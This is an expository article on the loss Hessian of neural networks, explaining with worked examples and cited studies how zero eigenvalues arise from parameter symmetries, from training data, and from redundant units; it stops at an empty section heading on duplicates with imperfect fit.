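# Separating symmetry-induced and data-induced zero eigenvalues of the loss Hessian

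## The loss Hessian and its zero eigenvalues

The loss Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error with respect to the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It describes how the error curves around a given setting of the parameters. At a trained network, most eigenvalues of this matrix are usually zero or very close to it, so the parameters can move slightly in many directions while the error hardly changes. Some of these directions come from the network's design, because different parameter settings can compute the same function. Others come from the training data, because no example depends on some part of the network and changing that part does not affect the error. Both kinds of direction have eigenvalue zero, so they cannot be distinguished from the eigenvalues alone.

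The difference between symmetry-induced and data-induced zero eigenvalues matters because researchers use the Hessian to estimate how many parameters a network effectively has and how well it will do on data outside the training set.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

A network maps an input x to an output f(x). Each of the N training examples pairs an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, the output the network should give. The loss L averages a penalty for the mismatch between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ over all N examples. For numerical outputs, the penalty is usually the squared loss, ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

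The gradient is the list of first derivatives of L, one for each parameter. Training follows it downhill in small steps. A valley floor, a ridge and a hilltop all have zero gradient, so at such a point only higher derivatives can tell them apart. A network with M parameters has M × M second derivatives, and together they form the Hessian H. Around a point with zero gradient, moving the parameters by a small vector δ changes the loss by

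½ δᵀHδ + terms of third and higher order in δ.

An eigenvector of H is a nonzero vector v that satisfies Hv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If v has length 1, a step of size t along it changes the loss by ½λt², to second order. The loss therefore rises on both sides if λ is positive and falls on both sides if λ is negative. If λ is zero, the quadratic term is zero and v is a null direction of the Hessian.

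A zero eigenvalue is a weaker condition than constant loss along the eigenvector. For example, t⁴ has a zero second derivative at t = 0 but increases on either side. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts at a trained network and moves along null directions to find other networks with the same behaviour. Higher-order terms can change the loss even along an exact null direction, so the method briefly runs gradient descent after each step to restore the original outputs. Numerical calculations also return small values instead of exact zeros, so the method treats a direction as flat when its eigenvalue is below a set fraction of the largest one. This fraction ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ depending on the experiment.

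### The Gauss–Newton matrix and the residual term

The parameters affect the loss only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts. Let Jᵢ be the row of first derivatives of the output on input xᵢ, with one entry per parameter. Stacked over the training inputs, these rows form the Jacobian. For squared loss and a single output,

H = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ + (1/N) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇²f(xᵢ).

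The sum built from the Jacobian is the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. The rest of the Hessian is the residual term, which weights the second derivatives of the network's output on each example by the remaining error on that example. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025), a tutorial, gives two equivalent ways to obtain G. The first is to replace the network with its linear approximation and take the Hessian of the resulting loss, and the second is to take the full Hessian and drop the terms that contain the network's second derivatives.

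For any direction v, the number vᵀGv is the average of (Jᵢv)² over the training examples. An average of squares is never negative, and it is zero only if every square is zero. So G has no negative eigenvalues, and v is a null direction of G exactly when moving along v changes no training output to first order. The residual term can shift an eigenvalue up or down, and any negative eigenvalue of H has to come from it.

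If the network fits every label exactly, every error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is zero, so the residual term vanishes and H equals G. Close to an exact fit, H and G are nearly equal. For a loss summed over examples, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) states that if ∇²f(xᵢ) has norm at most C for every example, then H − G has norm at most C times the sum of the absolute errors.

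Training often leaves some error. For that case, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci et al., 2017) gives a looser reason for ignoring the residual term. Near a minimum, the gradients of the individual examples cancel on average, even though none need be zero. If the errors are also uncorrelated with the network's second derivatives, the residual term averages out as well. That condition may not hold, so it has to be checked case by case. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. No finite parameters bring this loss to zero, so some error always remains.

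### A model with three parameters

A very small network already has both kinds of zero. It takes two numbers x1 and x2, combines them in one hidden unit with weights b1 and b2, and multiplies the result by an output weight a:

f(x) = a(b1·x1 + b2·x2).

Suppose the training set has one input, (1,0), with label 2, and training has reached a = 2, b1 = 1, b2 = 0. The output is 2 · 1 = 2, so the fit is exact and H equals G. The derivatives of the output are b1·x1 + b2·x2 = 1 with respect to a, a·x1 = 2 with respect to b1, and a·x2 = 0 with respect to b2. The Jacobian is therefore (1,2,0), and the Hessian has rows (1,2,0), (2,4,0) and (0,0,0). Its eigenvalues are 5, 0 and 0.

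The eigenvalue 5 belongs to the direction (1,2,0). One of the zeros belongs to (2,−1,0), which raises a and lowers b1 so that their product stays the same to first order. This is the rescaling direction, since multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b1 and b2 by the same number leaves the function unchanged on every input. The other zero belongs to the b2 direction, because b2 multiplies x2, which is zero in the only training example.

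These two directions affect the loss differently once the steps are no longer tiny. Changing b2 alone keeps the loss at zero for a step of any size. Moving in a straight line along (2,−1,0) gives a = 2 + 2t and b1 = 1 − t, so the output is 2(1 − t²) and the loss is 2t⁴, which grows slowly at first. To keep the loss at exactly zero, the parameters have to follow the curve a·b1 = 2, which is tangent to (2,−1,0) at the starting point.

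Adding a second training example, the input (0,1) with label 0, keeps the fit exact because the model already outputs 0 there. The Jacobian gains the row (0,0,2), and the eigenvalues of the averaged loss's Hessian become 2.5, 2 and 0. The largest eigenvalue drops from 5 to 2.5 only because the loss is now averaged over two examples instead of one. The eigenvalue in the b2 direction rises from 0 to 2 because b2 now affects a training output. The eigenvalue in the rescaling direction, (2,−1,0), remains 0. For a general input (x1, x2), the Jacobian row at this parameter setting is (x1, 2·x1, 2·x2), and its product with (2,−1,0) is 2·x1 − 2·x1 = 0, so no further example can make that eigenvalue nonzero while the fit remains exact.

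*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) proves a general formula that covers this case. If a network has no nonlinearities and each weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, the Gauss–Newton matrix has q(r + K − q) nonzero eigenvalues. The number of independent directions that the inputs span is r, the number of outputs is K, and q is the smallest of r, K and the widths of the hidden layers. The three-parameter model has one output and one hidden unit, so q = 1 and the count equals r, which is one with the single input and two with both. Since an input has only two coordinates, r never exceeds 2, so at least one of the three eigenvalues stays at zero however large the dataset grows.

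When the fit is imperfect, a symmetry may no longer produce an exact zero eigenvalue. Suppose the label of the single input (1,0) changes from 2 to 2.1 while the parameters stay the same. The error is then −0.1, and the residual term adds −0.1 to the two Hessian entries that couple a with b1. The eigenvalues become roughly 4.92, 0.08 and 0. With the label 1.9, they are roughly 5.08, −0.08 and 0. Rescaling still leaves the function unchanged, but its exact zero has become a small eigenvalue, positive or negative depending on the sign of the error. The gradient is nonzero in both cases, so training has not finished at these points. Measured spectra commonly come from such points.

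### The bulk and the outliers

Much of the interest in the zero eigenvalues of real networks began with *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016), which computed exact Hessians for networks small enough to allow it. After training on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, most eigenvalues were at or near zero, and a few were large and positive. These groups are now called the bulk and the outliers. Adding hidden units mostly added eigenvalues to the bulk. The same pattern appeared on a toy task, separating two clouds of points in the plane, with networks of 18 to 434 parameters. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the bulk, and they grew when the clouds overlapped more. The paper concluded that the bulk reflects the size of the network and the outliers reflect the data.

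The 2017 paper explained this by noting that, with one output, each example adds a rank-one matrix to the Gauss–Newton matrix G. G therefore has at least M − N zero eigenvalues for a network with M parameters and N examples. Sagun and colleagues also reported that the number of outliers matches the number of classes. The match was close for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Using a threshold set by eye, they counted 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers for 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 classes. The match was poor for smooth tanh units, where a count based on the largest gap in the spectrum gave only 2 or 3 outliers with up to 20 classes. After long training, some eigenvalues were still negative, though far smaller in magnitude than the outliers.

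*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirmed the pattern on VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images, and attributed the concentration at zero to the model having far more parameters than training images. It also split the Hessian into the Gauss–Newton matrix, which produced the outliers, and the residual term, which contributed most of the energy in the bulk. Dropping the residual term is therefore fairly safe when studying the largest eigenvalues but risky when studying the smallest.

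Later work on language models complicates this description. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated spectra for a model with 150 million parameters. They often found a head of large eigenvalues, about as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary, followed by a tail that decays as a power law. Their method cannot distinguish eigenvalues smaller than about 1/1,500,000 of the largest from exact zeros. The full Hessian also had negative eigenvalues. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) found very large negative eigenvalues in an open-weight OpenAI model of about 120 billion parameters, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss they measured. They call the result only indicative because they computed that loss on a public text collection without knowing what the model had been trained on.

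The count M − N can miss zeros, as the three-parameter model shows. It correctly guarantees two zeros with one example and one zero with two. With three examples it guarantees none, but the rescaling zero remains. Larger networks behave similarly. Arjevani (2026), in a paper that deliberately reuses the 2016 title, points out that the bulk persists when examples far outnumber parameters, and even in the expected loss, which averages over the whole data distribution. A shortage of examples therefore cannot be the full explanation. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, propose another cause: changes to the parameters that almost, but not exactly, preserve the network's function.

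Most work summarizes the spectrum with a single number. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so a zero adds nothing to it. The determinant is their product, so a single zero makes it zero. Flatness is how well the loss stays low as the parameters move away from a minimum, and it is often measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue. How to treat the zeros in any of these measures depends on which zeros more data would remove and which would remain even if the training set contained every possible input.

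## Zero eigenvalues caused by parameter symmetries

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same on every input. Only continuous symmetries, which can move the parameters by an arbitrarily small amount, cause zero eigenvalues. The settings that a continuous symmetry can reach from a given setting form its orbit. The direction in which it starts to move the parameters is its generator, which is tangent to the orbit. In the three-parameter model at (a, b1, b2) = (2,1,0), the generator is the rescaling direction (2,−1,0).

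### From invariance to a null direction

Let θ be the full list of parameters. A number α sets how far the symmetry moves them, and ψ(θ, α) is the setting it reaches from θ, with ψ(θ, 0) = θ. For rescaling, ψ multiplies a by e^α and divides b1 and b2 by e^α. The loss stays the same, so

L(ψ(θ, α)) = L(θ) for every θ and every α.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, differentiated this equation to find what a symmetry implies for the gradient and the Hessian. The first step is to differentiate with respect to α, at α = 0. The right-hand side does not contain α, so its derivative is zero. On the left, the chain rule gives the gradient ∇L times the rate at which the parameters move, which is the generator v:

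∇L(θ) · v(θ) = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the generator. This holds at every θ, so the equation can be differentiated again, now with respect to θ. Both factors depend on θ, and the product rule gives

Hv + (Dv)ᵀ∇L = 0,

where Dv is the matrix of first derivatives of the generator with respect to the parameters. At a critical point, which is any setting where the gradient is zero, the second term vanishes and Hv = 0. The generator is then a null direction of the Hessian.

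Bamler and Mandt (2018), in *Improving Optimization for Models With Continuous Symmetry Breaking*, reached the same conclusion geometrically. Their simplest example is matrix factorization, which approximates a large matrix by a product UᵀV of two smaller matrices. Applying the same rotation to all columns of U and V leaves the product unchanged, so every minimum belongs to a connected set of equally good minima. The gradient is zero everywhere on that set, so Hv, its rate of change along a direction v tangent to the set, is also zero.

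Both arguments use only the loss. If the symmetry also preserves the network's output on every input, differentiating f(x; ψ(θ, α)) = f(x; θ) with respect to α shows that the Jacobian row for any input x is orthogonal to v. The Gauss–Newton matrix G is built from these rows, so Gv = 0. Kühn and Rosenow point out that this stronger result holds at arbitrary parameters, including those of an untrained network, whereas the Hessian result requires a critical point.

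### Translation, scale and rescaling

Kunin and colleagues worked out three families of symmetry that common network components produce. In the table, A and B are separate groups of parameters. The vectors θ_A, g_A and 1_A are zero outside A. Within A, θ_A contains the parameters, g_A contains the corresponding gradient entries, and 1_A contains ones.

| Family | Transformation | Generator v | Hv | vᵀHv |
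|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | add a constant to every parameter in A | 1_A | 0 | 0 |
| Scale | multiply A by a positive number | θ_A | −g_A | 0 |
| Rescaling | multiply A by a positive number and divide B by it | θ_A − θ_B | −(g_A − g_B) | −2 θ_A·g_A |

Translation symmetries occur in classifiers that end in softmax. Softmax turns scores, called logits, into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Each unit in the last hidden layer contributes to the logits through its own column of weights, and adding a constant to the whole column shifts all the logits equally. Adding a constant to all the output biases has the same effect. A last hidden layer of h units therefore gives h + 1 generators, or h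 if there are no output biases.

The softmax generators are the same at every parameter setting, so Dv is zero and Hv = 0 everywhere, whether or not training has finished. Arjevani proves the count of h + 1 for two-class networks in a different way, without assuming anything about the layers below the last one. Kühn and Rosenow observed the effect in a network with 20 inputs, a linear hidden layer of 20 units and 3 outputs. It had 60 nonzero eigenvalues with squared loss and 40 with softmax and cross-entropy, one fewer for each hidden unit.

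Scale symmetry comes from batch normalization. During training, this operation subtracts the mean of a unit's input over the current batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number multiplies the numerator and the standard deviation alike, so the result is unchanged. The generator is the vector of those parameters itself, and the identity becomes Hθ_A = −g_A. (The subtraction also cancels the bias entirely, so the bias alone has a translation symmetry.)

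The curvature along θ_A is zero at every point, because the orbit is a straight ray from the origin and the loss is constant on it, but this does not make θ_A a null direction. Arjevani illustrates the difference with the function ξ² − ζ², which is constant along the diagonals through the origin although its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2. The same can happen with a loss that has scale symmetry, such as L = ½(w2/w1)², which depends only on the ratio of two weights. At (w1, w2) = (1,1), the gradient is (−1,1) and the Hessian has rows (3,−2) and (−2,1). The Hessian maps (1,1) to (1,−1), which is minus the gradient, consistent with the identity. Its eigenvalues are both nonzero, about 4.24 and −0.24. At the minimum (1,0), where the gradient vanishes, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.

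More generally, a symmetric matrix H must have both positive and negative eigenvalues if vᵀHv is zero but Hv is not. A network with a batch-normalized unit whose incoming parameters still have a nonzero gradient therefore has at least one negative Hessian eigenvalue. Some negative eigenvalues in measured spectra may occur only because training stopped before the gradient reached zero.

ReLU units have a rescaling symmetry. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a unit with incoming weights 1 and 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 has the generator (1,2,−1,−3) in those four parameters. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, has the same symmetry, and so does the linear hidden unit of the three-parameter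 model.

Because the gradient is perpendicular to the generator, gradient descent with infinitely small steps never moves along the generator. Kunin and colleagues show that, for each rescaling symmetry, this conserves the squared length of the incoming parameters minus that of the outgoing ones. In the three-parameter model, b1² + b2² − a² keeps its initial value, which is −3 for any run that ends at (2,1,0). The starting point therefore determines where on the orbit training stops. Finite steps conserve the quantity only approximately.

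### Why the zero disappears away from a minimum

Take the three-parameter model with its single input (1,0) and label 2, and consider only a and b1. At a = b1 = 2 the output is 4, so the error is 2 and the gradient is (4,4). The generator is (2,−2), which points along (1,−1). The Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix are

H = [[4, 6], [6, 4]] and G = [[4, 4], [4, 4]].

G maps (1,−1) to zero, but H maps it to (−2,2), so (1,−1) is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue −2. The symmetry is still exact. The identity also still holds exactly, because H times (2,−2) is (−4,4), which cancels the gradient term (4,−4).

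The eigenvalue is nonzero because the orbit is curved. The output stays at 4 along the hyperbola a·b1 = 4, but a straight step to a = 2 + t and b1 = 2 − t changes it to 4 − t². With a label of 2, the loss becomes ½(2 − t²)² = 2 − 2t² + ½t⁴, which falls at first because leaving the hyperbola moves the output toward the label. With a label of 6, the same step would move the output away from the label, and the eigenvalue would be +2. At this parameter setting, the eigenvalue equals the label minus the output for any label.

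Kühn and Rosenow give a simpler example, the ring-shaped loss (x² + y² − 1)², which does not change under rotations about the origin. At the minimum (1,0), the curvature along (0,1) is zero. At (2,0) it is 12, because a straight step along (0,1) moves outward from the circle of radius 2 and increases the loss.

Multiplying the second-order identity by v gives the general rule that Kunin and colleagues state:

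vᵀHv = −∇L · ψ″,

where ψ″ is the second derivative of ψ with respect to α at α = 0. The curvature along a generator thus depends on the gradient that remains and on how the path along the orbit accelerates. It goes to zero as training converges, provided the gradient of the loss itself goes to zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevents that by stopping training where the two gradients balance, and this makes it useful as a test for rescaling zeros. Anyone who wants to count exact symmetry zeros at an unfinished network should look for them in G.

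### Linear layers and attention

Two linear layers with nothing between them compute W2·W1·x, where W1 and W2 are their weight matrices. Replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix Q, since W2·Q⁻¹·Q·W1 = W2·W1. Rescaling single units is the special case in which Q is diagonal with positive entries. Near the identity, Q can be written as e^(αA), where α is small and A is any square matrix as wide as the hidden layer. The generator, which is the derivative at α = 0, changes W1 by A·W1 and W2 by −W2·A. To first order, these changes add W2·A·W1·x and −W2·A·W1·x to the output, which cancel on every input.

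If the hidden layer has h units, A has h² entries that can vary independently. Kühn and Rosenow divide the resulting symmetries into h rescalings, h(h − 1)/2 rotations, and the same number of hyperbolic rotations, which stretch the hidden layer along one axis while compressing it along another. For h inputs, h hidden units and K outputs, with K no larger than h, they constructed h² mutually perpendicular generators, which proves that none is redundant. The network has h² + hK parameters, so hK nonzero eigenvalues remain, in agreement with the rank formula of Singh and colleagues. For their network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the generators account for 400 zero eigenvalues out of 460 eigenvalues in total.

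Biases add h generators, because a change in the output bias can undo any shift in the hidden layer's bias. In a hidden layer wider than both the input and the output, some choices of A change neither weight matrix. Subtracting these leaves h² − (h − d)(h − K) generators for the weights, where d is the number of inputs. For example, a network with one input, two hidden units and one output has 4 − 1 = 3 generators for its four weights. When the hidden width lies between d and K, redundancy in the weights creates further null directions that no choice of A produces.

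Nonlinear networks often contain pairs of linear layers. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes two such pairs in each attention head, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text. A head scores pairs of positions using only the product of its query matrix and the transpose of its key matrix, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the scores unchanged. The same applies to the product of its value and output matrices. If all four matrices have an inner width of 64, the head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 generators. Twelve such heads acting on vectors of length 768 have 98,304 generators for about 2.36 million weights, or roughly 4%. This count assumes that nothing else acts on the queries and keys before the head multiplies them.

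### How many symmetry directions a ReLU network has

A ReLU between two layers leaves only the rescalings from this large group, one for each hidden unit. Consider a network with two inputs, three ReLU units, one output and biases throughout. It has 13 parameters: 6 incoming weights, 3 hidden biases, 3 outgoing weights and an output bias. The three rescaling generators share no parameters, so they are independent, and G can have at most 10 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the data. Adding a second hidden layer of three units gives 25 parameters and 6 generators, so at most 19 eigenvalues can be nonzero.

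Whether a network can reach these maximums depends on its functional dimension, which is the largest rank the Jacobian can have at a given parameter setting for any choice of inputs. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) defined this quantity in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) showed that its maximum equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units for every fully connected ReLU network whose input and hidden layers have at least two units. Both small networks therefore have parameter settings and datasets for which G has only the 3 or 6 zero eigenvalues caused by symmetries.

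Other parameter settings have more zero eigenvalues. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports estimates of the functional dimension at 5,000 parameter settings for each of several architectures. At depth 4, the estimate reached its maximum at 25%, 48% and 66% of settings for widths 5, 10 and 15. At depth 6, it did so at only 1%, 3% and 5%. The number of generators is thus usually a lower bound on the number of null directions of G, and deep, narrow networks often have more.

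These additional zeros do not come from an undiscovered smooth symmetry. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved that positive rescalings and reorderings of units are the only quasianalytic maps of the whole parameter space that preserve the network's function. A quasianalytic map is a smooth map that is determined everywhere by its Taylor series at one point. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose hidden layers have at least two channels. Particular parameter settings can have other redundancies, for example where a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, but these do not extend to a quasianalytic symmetry of the whole space.

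The same work gives the count for other architectures. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position of an image, so it has one rescaling per channel, however large the image is. In a residual block, a shortcut adds the block's input to its output. This ties the scales of the input and output channels together, so only the channels inside the block can be rescaled independently.

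A generator can also vanish. Ramakrishnan (2026) shows in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* that rescaling a unit leaves the parameters unchanged only if all the unit's weights and its bias are zero. Arjevani's general formula accounts for such cases. At a critical point, the number of null directions due to a symmetry group is the group's dimension minus the dimension of the subgroup that leaves the parameters unchanged. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers of h units each, this is normally 2h. Two-class cross-entropy adds the h + 1 softmax directions, making 3h + 1 in total.

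These totals are small compared with the number of parameters. Deng and colleagues calculate that in a deep, fully connected network of constant width W, rescalings account for about 1/(W + 1) of the parameter directions. Kühn and Rosenow trained a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, 10 classes and no biases. It has 410,880 parameters, with 256 rescaling directions and 128 softmax directions, which together make up less than 0.1% of the total. Removing the ReLUs raises the number of directions that preserve the function to 383,232, or about 93%. Exact symmetries therefore explain most of the zero eigenvalues in a linear network but very few in a ReLU network. To explain the ReLU network's other near-zero eigenvalues, Kühn and Rosenow propose symmetries of the linear network that the ReLU breaks only weakly.

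### Why permutations produce no zeros

Exchanging two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the function unchanged, and a layer of h units has h! possible orderings. These exchanges do not produce zero eigenvalues, because the derivation requires a number α that can shrink to zero, and an exchange of two units cannot be made arbitrarily small. Bamler and Mandt write that such discrete symmetries produce isolated minima, whereas a continuous symmetry produces a connected set of them.

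The three-parameter model also has a discrete symmetry, because reversing the signs of all three parameters preserves the function. This reversal maps (2,1,0) to (−2,−1,0), which lies on a separate branch of the curve a·b1 = 2. The loss has the same curvature at both points, and the symmetry adds no null direction at either. Zhao and colleagues note that, under known conditions, the only parameter changes that preserve a tanh network's function are reordering units and reversing signs, both of which are discrete. A tanh network trained with squared loss therefore normally has no symmetry-induced zeros.

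Deng and colleagues compared the two kinds of symmetry using covering numbers. A covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover all the functions a network with bounded weights can compute, and its exponent in 1/ε reflects the dimension of that set. Each rescaling lowers the exponent in their bound by one. Permutations divide the bound by the number of orderings, about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ for a layer of 128 units, but they remove no dimensions because the exponent stays the same.

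ReLU networks have a less obvious discrete equivalence, which follows from ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Ramakrishnan gives an example with two inputs and three hidden units. Reversing the signs of every incoming weight and hidden bias, and changing the output bias from −6 to −10, leaves the function unchanged, although no rescaling or reordering turns one parameter setting into the other. This change is also a jump, so it creates no null direction.

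A discrete symmetry constrains the Hessian at any point it leaves fixed, such as one where two units have identical weights. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) shows that if the symmetry is a linear transformation, such as an exchange of units, it must also leave the Hessian at that point unchanged. This restricts the Hessian's eigenvectors but doesn't force any eigenvalue to be zero. Duplicate units do produce zero eigenvalues, but the exchange symmetry is not the cause.

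### Symmetries of the function and symmetries of the loss

Some transformations preserve the loss while changing the function. Zhao and colleagues give an example from self-supervised learning (training without labels), in which the loss of a linear network f(x) = Wx depends only on the dot products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but preserves every dot product. The second-order identity still applies because its derivation used only the loss, so the generator of the rotation is a null direction of H at every critical point.

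It need not be a null direction of G elsewhere. In the ring-shaped loss, suppose the model's only parameters are x and y, and it outputs them unchanged. The model is linear in its parameters, so G equals H. At (2,0), G therefore has curvature 12 along the rotation, whereas it would have zero curvature along a symmetry that preserved the outputs.

Softmax falls between these cases because its shift changes the logits but not the probabilities. If the logits count as the output, the Jacobian does not map the generator to zero, but G does at every parameter setting. This is because the shift moves all the logits of an example equally, even in the linearized network, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the cross-entropy. It is simplest to treat the probabilities as a classifier's output, which makes the shift a symmetry of the function.

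The training loss can also have symmetries that come from the data. With the single training input (1,0), the loss of the three-parameter model does not depend on b2. This is a translation symmetry, so H sends the b2 direction to zero everywhere, just as it does for a softmax shift. The second-order identity applied to the training loss alone therefore cannot separate symmetry-induced zeros from data-induced ones. The difference appears only on other inputs, such as (0,1).

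*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) distinguishes "empirical-null" directions from "gauge redundancies". An empirical-null direction changes no training output to first order at one parameter setting. A gauge redundancy comes from a transformation that preserves the network's function on essentially every input, and only this kind corresponds to a symmetry-induced zero. Some directions change no output on any input to first order but still do not come from a symmetry, because they have this property only at particular parameter settings, such as those with duplicate or inactive units.

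## Zero eigenvalues caused by redundant units

The Hessian has zero eigenvalues when a hidden unit contributes nothing to the output, or when changes to several units cancel. These zero eigenvalues do not come from a symmetry, and more data would not remove them.

Let J(x) be the Jacobian row for an input x at a parameter setting θ, and let K be the set of directions v for which J(x)v = 0 on every possible input, not only on the training inputs. K always contains the directions tangent to the orbit, because moving along the orbit changes no output. Any other direction in K is redundancy-induced, and the number of independent redundancy-induced directions is the dimension of K minus the dimension of the orbit. Every direction in K is a null direction of the Gauss–Newton matrix G for any dataset.

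In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) describe the parameter settings that have no redundancy in networks with one hidden layer whose units have a rescaling symmetry. They call a setting regular if K contains only orbit directions and every rescaling changes the parameters. A setting is not regular if a unit's incoming or outgoing weights are all zero, if two units compute the same feature, or if the units' outputs and their derivatives are linearly dependent in some other way.

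### Silent units

The three-parameter model becomes redundant when a = 0. Its Jacobian row is (b1·x1 + b2·x2, a·x1, a·x2). At (a, b1, b2) = (0,1,0) this row is (x1, 0, 0), so the b1 and b2 directions are both null on every input. The rescaling generator there lies along b1, so the b1 direction is symmetry-induced and the b2 direction is redundancy-induced. At (2,1,0), the b2 direction was null only because the single training input had x2 = 0.

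A unit with d incoming weights, a bias and no outgoing weight has d + 1 null directions, because nothing it computes reaches the output. All of them are redundancy-induced if it is a tanh unit, but if it is a ReLU unit, one is the rescaling direction and the other d are redundancy-induced.

A ReLU unit can also be inactive because its pre-activation is never positive. If the inputs can be any real numbers, a unit in the first hidden layer with a nonzero incoming weight is active on some input, so if it is inactive on the whole training set, its zeros are data-induced. A unit in a deeper layer receives only non-negative numbers from the ReLU units below it, so no input can activate it if its incoming weights and bias are all negative. Such a unit, with h incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight, has h + 2 null directions, only one of which is a rescaling. The classification also depends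 on which inputs count as possible. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, even a first-layer unit can be inactive on every permitted image.

A redundancy-induced direction is always null for G, but it need not be null for H, even at a critical point. Suppose the three-parameter model is at (0,1,0) and its only training example is the input (0,1) with label 1. The output is 0 and the error is −1. All three derivatives of the output are zero on this input, so the gradient and G are both zero. The residual term, however, puts −1 in the two entries of H that couple a with b2, so the eigenvalues of H are 1, −1 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 points along b1, the rescaling direction. The loss is also constant along b2, but b2 is not a null direction of H because raising a and b2 together lowers the loss.

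Arjevani gives the general rule that level directions outside the orbit are guaranteed to be null for H only at a local minimum or maximum. At a saddle point, redundancy may therefore be impossible to detect from H alone.

### Two identical tanh units

Duplicated units show that a null direction can be level or can merely look flat to second order. Consider

f(x) = a1·tanh(w1·x) + a2·tanh(w2·x).

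This network has no continuous symmetry, so its orbits are single points. If w1 and w2 are nonzero and differ in absolute value, and a1 and a2 are nonzero, the four derivatives of f are linearly independent functions of x. With enough data, G then has no zero eigenvalues.

Now let w1 = w2 = w. The Jacobian row becomes

J(x) = (tanh(wx), tanh(wx), a1·x·s(x), a2·x·s(x)), with s(x) = 1 − tanh²(wx),

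where the entries are the derivatives with respect to a1, a2, w1 and w2. Only two different functions of x appear in it, so two of the four directions are null on every input. They are (1,−1,0,0), which shifts weight from one output connection to the other, and (0,0,a2,−a1), which moves the two input weights apart.

Because both units compute the same number, f depends on their output weights only through the sum a1 + a2. A step of any size along (1,−1) in these weights therefore leaves the function, and so the loss, unchanged.

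The input-weight direction behaves differently. A step of size t gives w1 = w + a2·t and w2 = w − a1·t. The first-order changes in the output are a1·a2·t·x·s(x) and −a2·a1·t·x·s(x), which cancel. The second-order changes add up to

−a1·a2·(a1 + a2)·t²·x²·tanh(wx)·s(x).

At an exact fit, the error after the step is proportional to t², so the loss, which squares the error, rises as t⁴.

As an example, let a1 = a2 = w = 1 and train on the inputs 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, with labels that the network fits exactly. The eigenvalues of H are about 1.43, 0.05, 0 and 0. The network has four parameters and four training examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the zeros. Changing the two input weights to 1 + t and 1 − t raises the loss by about 0.16t⁴ for small t.

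In the three-parameter model, the loss also rose as the fourth power along a straight line in the rescaling direction, but a curved path kept it at zero. No curved path does so here, because small adjustments to the other parameters add multiples of tanh(x) and x·s(x) to the output, and these cannot reproduce x²·tanh(x)·s(x). The best adjustment only reduces the rise to about 0.007t⁴, so the direction is null but not level.

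This affects the volume of the region around the minimum where the loss stays within a permitted rise. If the permitted rise shrinks by a factor of 10,000, the permitted distance from the minimum shrinks by a factor of 100 along a quadratic direction, by a factor of 10 along a fourth-power direction, and not at all along a level direction. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along both the fourth-power and the level direction, so the second-order expansion cannot determine how this volume scales at a degenerate minimum, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*.

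*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) defines the rank of a parameter setting as the smallest number of hidden units needed to compute the same function. The duplicated network has two units but rank one. If the rank equals the number of units, only the discrete symmetries preserve the function. Random initial weights almost never contain exact duplicates, but nearly equal units produce eigenvalues close to zero.

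### Duplicates when the fit is imperfect

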